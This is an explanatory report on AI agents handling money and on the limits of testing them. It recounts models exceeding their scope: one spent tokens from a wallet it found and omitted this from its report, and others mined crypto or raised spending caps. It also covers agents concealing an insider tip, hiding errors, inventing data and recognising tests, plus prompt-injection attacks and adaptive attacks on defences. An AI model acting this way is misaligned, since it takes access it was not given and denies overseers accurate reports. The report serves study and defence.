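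OpenAI then turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the entire run, not just the latest action. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI gave no detection rate and acknowledged that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Tests built from known failures also provide better evidence about those failures than about new ones.

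Watching the whole run is an improvement, but it works less well for payments because a monitor has to see several steps before it can recognise a pattern. If it recognises the split invoice at the fifth payment, $24,500 has already left the account, and on a public blockchain the company can't take it back.

### The test-wallet incident

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI disclosed this in October, and *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives a fairly full account. The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family, the generation before OpenAI's current flagship. Its task was to revise a prototype crypto trading app and make it work on Sepolia, a copy of the Ethereum blockchain for testing software. Its tokens have little or no real value.

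The assignment included replacing placeholder addresses with working smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. If the model found no suitable contracts, it was allowed to publish new ones, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Publishing a contract requires a network fee, but OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from an account it found for itself, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

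After failing to get free test tokens, the model checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases (lists of words that can unlock a crypto account) and found one with enough tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the model's written reasoning, which considered whether using such funds was ethical and concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens were worthless. The model published the contract and reported the task complete, but did not mention whose tokens had paid for it.

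The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model did not transfer any tokens to another wallet. The account it had unlocked only paid the network fees, so headlines that described this as robbery made it sound worse than it was. OpenAI lists 19 such incidents on its disclosure page. It added four that week, including this one, and rated two of the others as critical, but not this one.

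The steps the model took matter more for payment agents than the sum involved. Publishing a contract on Sepolia was an authorised action, and anyone can look up the balance of a public blockchain address. A check that covered only whether the agent was allowed to publish contracts would have approved the final step. To stop it, the check would have had to cover which account was paying. In a passage that Grigera Naón quotes, OpenAI concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm when it needs the owner's consent.

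OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, while auditing earlier runs. Someone who relied on the model's final report would have had no reason to look. The company has since expanded its monitoring and added protections to keep models off the live internet in similar tests. These protections are outside the model, so they don't depend on its judgement about whose money it may spend.

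This single case can't show how often models do such things. When OpenAI published six other incidents in September, it warned that individual reports do not indicate frequency. The case also can't show that the model would have spent tokens with real value, because the model partly justified its actions by saying that these tokens were worthless.

### Other agents that exceeded their scope

ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent, began mining cryptocurrency during its training, which means it used computers to do calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, the team learned of this when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but then matched the times of the alerts to training runs in which the agent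 had made the tool calls and run the code behind the traffic. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

No prompt asked for mining, and the tasks did not require it. *Let It Flow* calls it a side effect of reinforcement learning. The matching times are good evidence that the agent did the mining, but they don't explain why. Live Science suggests that mining was a way to get a higher score, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it did not help complete the tasks. Live Science also says that the original trigger is unclear and that ROME's training data may have included material about mining, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

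ROME cost its owner money without making a payment, by diverting processors the owner was paying for. A company that restricts only the payment tool could still lose money through an agent that rents servers or uses paid data services. After the incident, the researchers built training data on security, staying within set boundaries, and honest reporting.

*I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), found that with no attacker present, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one of twenty runs.

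### Simulated insider trading and later cases of concealment

Researchers saw an agent break a financial rule and conceal it as early as 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional company. The company was doing badly, and the model had failed to find promising ordinary trades when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it hid the tip when it explained the trade to its manager.

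The purchase would have been legal without the tip, so a check of only the order's share, amount and price would find nothing wrong. The order was a violation because the agent based it on a message it had read earlier, and the agent's explanation left out that connection.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers had deliberately put it under pressure, so the experiment is best read as an early demonstration that this can happen. It gives little evidence of how often current agents would do it. OpenAI's later *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a joint study with Apollo Research, reports cases in which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The study used a broader set of tests and did not repeat the trading experiment.

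Newer models have concealed things during ordinary work. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its development, wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users, and that some of the notes told it to invent missing data. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures used, without permission, an access key it had found online. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. An agent that values shares or checks a borrower's accounts could do serious damage by hiding errors or inventing data, without ever exceeding a payment limit.

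The incidents that researchers have collected often involve both unauthorised action and concealment. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and deceived someone. The catalogue includes only cases that somebody noticed and documented, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

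### Bad goals, weak understanding or unclear instructions

How developers should change their training depends on why agents do these things. If unclear instructions are to blame, an owner may be able to fix the problem without any training. One test of OpenAI's long-running model gives some support to the view that instructions are to blame. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for participants to post theirs on the public site GitHub, and the model posted there.

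The wallet task's instructions also had a gap, because OpenAI allowed the model to publish contracts but provided no money for the fee. A person might ask for a funded wallet, but training that rewards only finished tasks gives a model little reason to stop and ask. Developers could include tasks in training that can't be completed as written and give full marks for reporting the obstacle.

But clear instructions aren't always enough. OpenAI reported that in a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, models sometimes went beyond their scope even though the prompt named both the systems they could attack and several they could not. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In the Slack case, the model had to get around restrictions on its access to the outside world before it could post. Conflicting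 instructions about where to post don't explain why it bypassed those restrictions.

The model may instead have a weak understanding of permission, which fits its reasoning in the wallet case quite well. The model's reasoning turned to whether anyone would be harmed in order to decide whether it could properly use the funds. A low chance of harm does not establish the account owner's consent, just as a company's agent may not spend from a dormant account merely because nobody seems to need the money.

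Training could address this with pairs of cases in which the agent finds a working key to a funded account. The cases would be nearly identical, except that only one includes the account owner's authorisation. The agent gets credit for using the account when it is authorised, and for leaving the account alone and reporting the key when it is not. The amount of money at stake should vary across examples, so that the model learns to look for authorisation and not for signs that nobody will mind. The examples should also include long tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. This suggests that at least some of the violations came from forgetting, since better recall would do little if the models were ignoring instructions they remembered.

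Training may instead have produced a model that puts finishing the task ahead of staying within its scope. The blogger thezvi takes this view of OpenAI's long-running model in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, arguing that such models get around restrictions to complete the assigned task, even in ways the user obviously doesn't want. The wallet case is also compatible with this explanation. The model raised the question of permission more than once, each time settled on an answer that let it finish, and left the spending out of its report. GPT-4's simulated insider trading fits even better, because the model had been told that management disapproved of such trades.

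If this is the cause, more training on what is permitted may achieve little, because the model already recognises the rule and breaks it anyway. Developers would have to change what earns a reward, by grading the whole run and deducting points for unauthorised methods. For training to favour honesty, they would also have to ensure that a model loses more on average by hiding a violation than by reporting it. If it loses one point for a violation it reports, and the grader finds a quarter of the violations it doesn't report, the penalty for a concealed violation that is found must be more than four points.

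The omission in the wallet report is hard to interpret. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, but in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI says only that the agent did not disclose it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model may have seen nothing left to explain once it had justified the spending to itself. A model trained to write short summaries of completed work might also leave out the fee, just as it leaves out dozens of other steps.

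Experiments could help to separate these explanations. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling a model that researchers will be watching its progress closely. If the model then misbehaves less, that is evidence that it knew its developers would object. The warning might also work by reminding the model of the rules, so the test would need a comparison in which researchers restate the rules without mentioning monitoring. In the wallet task, they could explicitly ban the use of accounts that OpenAI had not supplied. If the model then stopped using such accounts but still used an unauthorised access key in a similar task, a weak understanding of permission would be a better explanation than unclear instructions.

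A weak understanding of permission seems the best explanation so far for the spending in the wallet case. This conclusion rests on one run and on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. Other incidents may well have other causes, so a developer who trains against only one cause could leave the rest untouched. Even before the causes are known, an owner can give an agent an acceptable way to stop. In the invoice example, the owner could tell the agent to pay suppliers promptly, and that its job is done once the software holds a payment for review.

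## Many agents built on the same model

The compounding formula applies only if failures are independent. Agents that run on the same model don't fail independently, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a payment agent that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails per day, and five or six fail on the worst day in three years. If the agents all fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 failures happen on one day in 1,000. At $5,000 per failure, a service that repays its customers would owe $25,000 to $30,000 on its worst day if failures are independent, and $5 million if they coincide. Losses that coincide are also much harder to insure.

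A company that tests only its own agent can't tell which of these situations it is in, because its agent fails on one day in 1,000 either way.

### When copies fail together

Copies of a model assign the same probabilities to the same input, but each copy samples its answer separately. If an invoice leads the model to pay an attacker in one run out of 1,000, then 1,000 agents that receive it will make about one bad payment between them. If the rate is 91%, as with the more effective hidden passage in the earlier example, they will make about 910. A large joint failure therefore requires an input that reaches many agents and usually makes the model fail.

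Let p(x) be the chance of failure on the input x that all the agents receive on a given day, and let p̄ be its average over all days. The correlation between the failures of any two agents is

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

and the variance of the number of failures among N agents is

N × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 if p(x) is the same every day and 1 if p(x) is always either 0 or 1. With 1,000 agents, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times larger than if the agents were independent.

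Measured correlations between copies can be far higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had language models answer 50 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula, a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra copies clearly didn't help much.

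### One message that works on every customer

An attacker who targets a popular payment service can open an account there and test hostile messages on their own agent, where other customers never see the failed attempts. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to all the other customers' agents at the same time. If finding that message takes $20,000 worth of work, using it on one wallet holding $500 would lose money, but 1,000 such wallets hold $500,000.

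*Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which language-model agents buy from and sell to one another. Under strong prompt injection, customer agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious seller, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. How much customers lost to the same message could therefore depend on their model. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may resist the same messages, but an attacker needs to find only one message that works.

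There is no well-documented real theft of this kind so far. The attack on 14 Bankr wallets looks similar, but nobody has established how the attacker got in. One advantage of sharing a model is that its provider can fix a weakness for every customer with one update.

### Sales that trigger more sales

Trading agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each sale lowers the price the others see. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how often the three models bought and sold in tests with price changes and a fake headline. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded at the same rates. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and decided what to do every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

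A headline claiming that regulators were investigating a company's accounts lowered its share price by 0.1% in a market without agents. When agents used DeepSeek's model, the same headline caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. One agent's sale moved the price by only about 12 cents in calm conditions, but the agents sold their whole positions within the same four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy. The price recovered within minutes, but in runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners had by then lost 5.2% of their holdings.

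DeepSeek agents also made price falls worse without any false news. In one test, an outside seller lowered the price by 2.6% when no agents were present. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the falling price led some of them to sell too, and 94% of runs ended in a flash crash. A larger outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When those agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%. Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna made neither fall worse, because that model never sold on price changes alone.

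The simulated stock was thinly traded, so its price was fairly easy to move. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts at Robinhood, but those agents would all have to trade the same stock and make decisions as the same model would.

Agents that act alike can also make market prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of language-model agents and traders who placed random orders. The more language-model agents there were, the more closely the price followed the stock's true value. The researchers then showed every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the reported value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors were five to seven times larger with only language-model agents in the market than with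 only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, did worst, with only 42% of its orders moving the price towards the stock's true value. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly reflect agents obeying planted instructions.

### Higher prices without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $4 a day at a competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $4 a day from then on. Over ten days, a seller earns $52 by undercutting on the first day and $100 if both keep their prices high. Two programs that learn from experience can discover this without communicating.

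The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar effect in financial trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They used simple reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. Each program estimated how profitable different order sizes were and updated its estimates after every trade. Well-informed traders usually lose some of their profit by competing aggressively with each other, but these programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

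They did this in two ways. In some markets, a program could detect from the price that another had traded aggressively, and it learned to respond with aggressive trades of its own. In markets with more random trading, programs sometimes lost money on aggressive orders through bad luck and then stopped placing them. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all came to trade cautiously, without any threat of retaliation.

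In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents set prices above the competitive level without communicating, and small changes in their instructions affected how high prices went.

The language-model customers in *Magentic Marketplace* shared a strong bias towards the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did. This could weaken competition, because sellers would have little reason to offer a lower price if most buyers behaved this way. The paper did not test for collusion.

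All of this evidence comes from simulations. It shows that agents can reach high prices without an agreement, but not how often they would in real markets, where new competitors can enter and regulators can intervene.

### Why aligning each agent with its owner is not enough

In the pricing experiments, the agents served their owners well, and customers paid the higher prices. Training an agent to pursue its owner's profit more faithfully could make this worse. To prevent it, a developer would have to train the agent to respect the interests of people outside the transaction, or at least to follow competition law, even when its owner would earn more by ignoring them.

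An owner may sensibly want an agent to sell quickly on bad news, because one small sale barely moves the price. The same instruction can cause a crash when hundreds of agents follow it. An agent can't prevent this by paying closer attention to its owner's wishes, since it doesn't know how many others are about to sell.

Aligning agents with their owners helps against hostile messages, because an agent that pays an attacker is failing its owner. But if every owner chooses the most reliable model, their agents all share its remaining weaknesses. Suppose the 1,000 companies in the first example all use a model that fails on one day in 1,000. If half of them switched to a model that fails twice as often but on different days, the average would rise from 1 failure a day to 1.5, while the worst day would fall from 1,000 failures to 500. No company has a reason to switch, though, because its own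 agent would fail more often. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), proved more generally that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still make society as a whole worse off.

### Human herds and mixed populations

Human traders and older algorithms herd too. In the Flash Crash of 2010, long before language models, US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Language models may even be less likely to follow a crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding test with language models. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals.

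That is a good reason not to assume that agents are worse than people, but the experiment tested whether agents copy others, and instances of the same model can act alike without copying anyone. If they all read the same headline, an agent that relies on its own information will sell like the rest.

Using different models, instructions and schedules makes agents less alike. Wang and Saxena tested how much this helps after the fake headline:

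| Agents in the simulated market | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All on DeepSeek's model | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's model with five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's model with decision cycles of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models hardly helped, because all three usually sold on this headline. It would have helped more with the false Associated Press report from 2013, because two of the models nearly always sold on that report and gpt-5.6-luna nearly always held. Varying the agents' instructions and timing helped more, but mainly by raising the number of agents needed for a crash. Even with varied timing, 600 agents crashed the market in 97% of runs.

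Models from different companies may also have similar weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike in trading scenarios, and that sharing a provider made no clear difference. They compared only seven models, so the finding about capability is tentative.

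The forecasting figures probably overstate the problem. An unexpected event makes every careful forecaster wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they choose. A more useful measure for an owner or regulator is how often different models make the same costly mistake on the same input.

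### What the authorities concluded

In 2025 a Bank of England report warned that AI could cause correlated behaviour, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use.

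By April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but it asked for further work on agents (The Corporate Law Journal, *FPC’s April Warning*). The Bank also told Parliament that it was running simulations, and it denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

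In June, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in the same way to the same triggers, and she raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. Seers' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a potential break with years of insisting that existing rules were enough.

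The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It also warns that a weakness at a common supplier could disrupt many firms at once, and that Britain's rules for critical suppliers would only partially address some of the risks from frontier AI.

In the same assessment, the committee found that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey published in October, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee also recognised that harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended.

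Business Quarter also reports that the Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. A firm mostly carries these out for itself, and it can't tell from its own tests how many other firms depend on the same model. From March 2027, British regulators will require firms to report their important outside suppliers in a common format, which should help to reveal where many firms rely on the same supplier. Agents that customers run themselves may still be missing from those reports.

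## What testing can show about rare failures

An owner can estimate how often a payment agent fails by running it on test payments and counting the mistakes. If there are none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will usually pass a short test. How much a clean result proves depends mainly on the number of test payments.

### The rule of three

By the earlier compounding formula, an agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

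(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such sets of n tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

For 20 runs without a failure, the rule gives 15%. This approximation is a little rough for so few tests. The exact formula gives 13.9%, which *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for an AI evaluation with no errors in 20 cases. An agent that pays the wrong party one time in eight would complete a 20-payment trial without a mistake about 7% of the time.

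Lower rates need far longer tests. The last column shows how long the agent in the earlier example, at 10,000 transactions a day, would take to make that many payments:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Equivalent period of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |

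The last row gives the rate of the $5 million mistake in that example. By contrast, 3,000 clean runs would be enough for the agent that buys data for 14 cents per purchase, because its owner could tolerate one failure in 1,000 purchases.

To pass such a test reliably, an agent has to fail much less often than the rate its owner wants to rule out. An agent that fails once in a million payments still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300,000. An owner who decides in advance to tolerate one mistake needs about 474,000 runs to support the same claim.

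Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much we should learn from a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate or at half that rate, and a tester tries 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result cuts those odds by only about 0.3%, whereas a single harmful answer nearly doubles them. Clean benchmark results are therefore good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

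### What the rule assumes

The tests have to be independent. An owner could reach 300,000 runs by putting 300 invoices through the agent 1,000 times each. But if the agent always fails on a kind that makes up 1 in 200 invoices, there is a 22% chance that the 300 include none of that kind, in which case repeating them would never reveal the problem.

Running each input only once can miss failures that appear over repeated runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when 10,000 answers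 were sampled for each request. An automated judge scored these answers. If it wrongly flagged an average of one answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms can't have been that common for every model.

The rule also counts only the failures that someone detects. If the owner's checks miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

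The test payments must also be drawn from the conditions in which the agent will be used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about language models in general and separates the probability of failure from its expected severity. A provider's clean record with other customers' payments may be weak evidence about a bank's own payments, and the shift bound shows how far the failure rate could differ between the two.

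Replaying real traffic is one way to make tests realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual ones. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times more common than predicted, mainly because the test software differed from the live system. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

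These forecasts covered consumer chat, not payments, but a bank could replay last month's invoices through a new model in much the same way, with the payment tool disconnected.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, so the count of clean runs starts again after an update.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

An owner can learn more from each test by measuring how likely the agent was to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the elicitation probability, the chance that a model gives an unwanted answer to a particular input. An agent may handle two invoices correctly in a test even though its chance of making a wrong payment is one in a million on the first and one in a thousand on the second. For a specific wrong answer, researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate this chance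 directly. Otherwise, they have to estimate it by sampling many answers.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the inputs. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of inputs. If the pattern holds, each tenfold increase in that number multiplies −log p for the riskiest input by the same factor.

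Here is a simplified example with two measured points and a factor of 0.75:

| Invoices | −log p for the riskiest invoice | Chance of a wrong payment on it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 3.80 | 1 in 45 |

The owner would probably have seen no wrong payments among the 1,000 test invoices, but according to the forecast, a much larger set will include some invoices on which the agent is fairly likely to fail.

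Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

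The experiments assumed that test and deployment requests came from the same source and that attackers did not adapt. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. An owner who tests 1,000 payments and then makes 3.65 million in a year would be extrapolating by a factor of 3,650.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast holds only if the highest scores keep following the line and the test set includes the kinds of input that carry the highest risk. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. Suppose a payment agent's most dangerous transactions are refunds in a foreign currency, which make up 1 in 5,000. A test of 1,000 payments has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the line would describe only the safer payments. A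 year of use would include about 730 of these refunds.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

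### Finding rare failures with fewer tests

Other researchers make failures more common during testing and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But a bank that rents a closed model can't run this test itself, because it can't alter the model's internal activity.

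*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures using only the model's answers. The method generates prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar ones and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, a failure that takes four rounds to reach has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

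The study's prompts come from an artificial source, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate failure rates in use. The study also covered wastefully long and repetitive answers, which can get gradually worse. A payment to the wrong account has no intermediate stages, so a bank would first have to find a measure that rises before the failure occurs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer tests because it uses the way failures cluster in recognisable kinds of input. It reports precise estimates for models with error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, so even the lowest of these rates is ten times the title's target.

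### Attackers who adapt

All these methods measure failures over some mix of inputs. If D(x) is the share of inputs that are x, and p(x) is the agent's chance of failing on x, then

average failure rate = sum over all x of D(x) × p(x)

An attacker, such as the sender of a hostile invoice, instead looks for the input x with the highest probability of failure, p(x). Suppose one wording makes the agent pay the wrong account 90% of the time but appears in only one ordinary invoice in 10 million. It adds 0.000009 percentage points to the average failure rate. Removing this weakness would barely change even an accurate measurement of that average, but an attacker who finds the wording can use it deliberately and succeed 90% of the time.

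Testing with a fixed list of known attacks can't rule out rare failures. If 300 attacks all fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the success rate of attacks of the same kind. At that rate, an attacker who tried such attacks at random would need about 100 attempts on average to succeed, and one who learned from each response would probably need fewer.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to get harmful answers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated methods that revised each attack based on earlier results, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original published results, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than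 90% of the time against most of the 12.

One of the 12 defences tested, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist instructions injected into the text it reads. Fixed attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four separate classifiers tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

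The researchers did not limit the attackers' computing power to what a typical criminal could afford, and the attacks on classifiers used the classifier's confidence score, which a bank would not show to outsiders. An attacker who can only send invoices would have a harder time. But the original tests had made these defences look almost perfect, so a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

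A failed attack can still be informative if the attacker is skilled. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure doesn't help tell them apart. A bank with a limited budget may therefore learn more from a few skilled attackers than from a longer list of old attacks.

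### Models that recognise a test

A test that finds no failures is also less convincing if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the test transcripts were identifiable from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A payment test may contain similar clues, such as round amounts, invented suppliers or a test network where the money is worthless.

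If a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and never fails on those, only about 3,000 of 300,000 clean runs provide evidence about real payments. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

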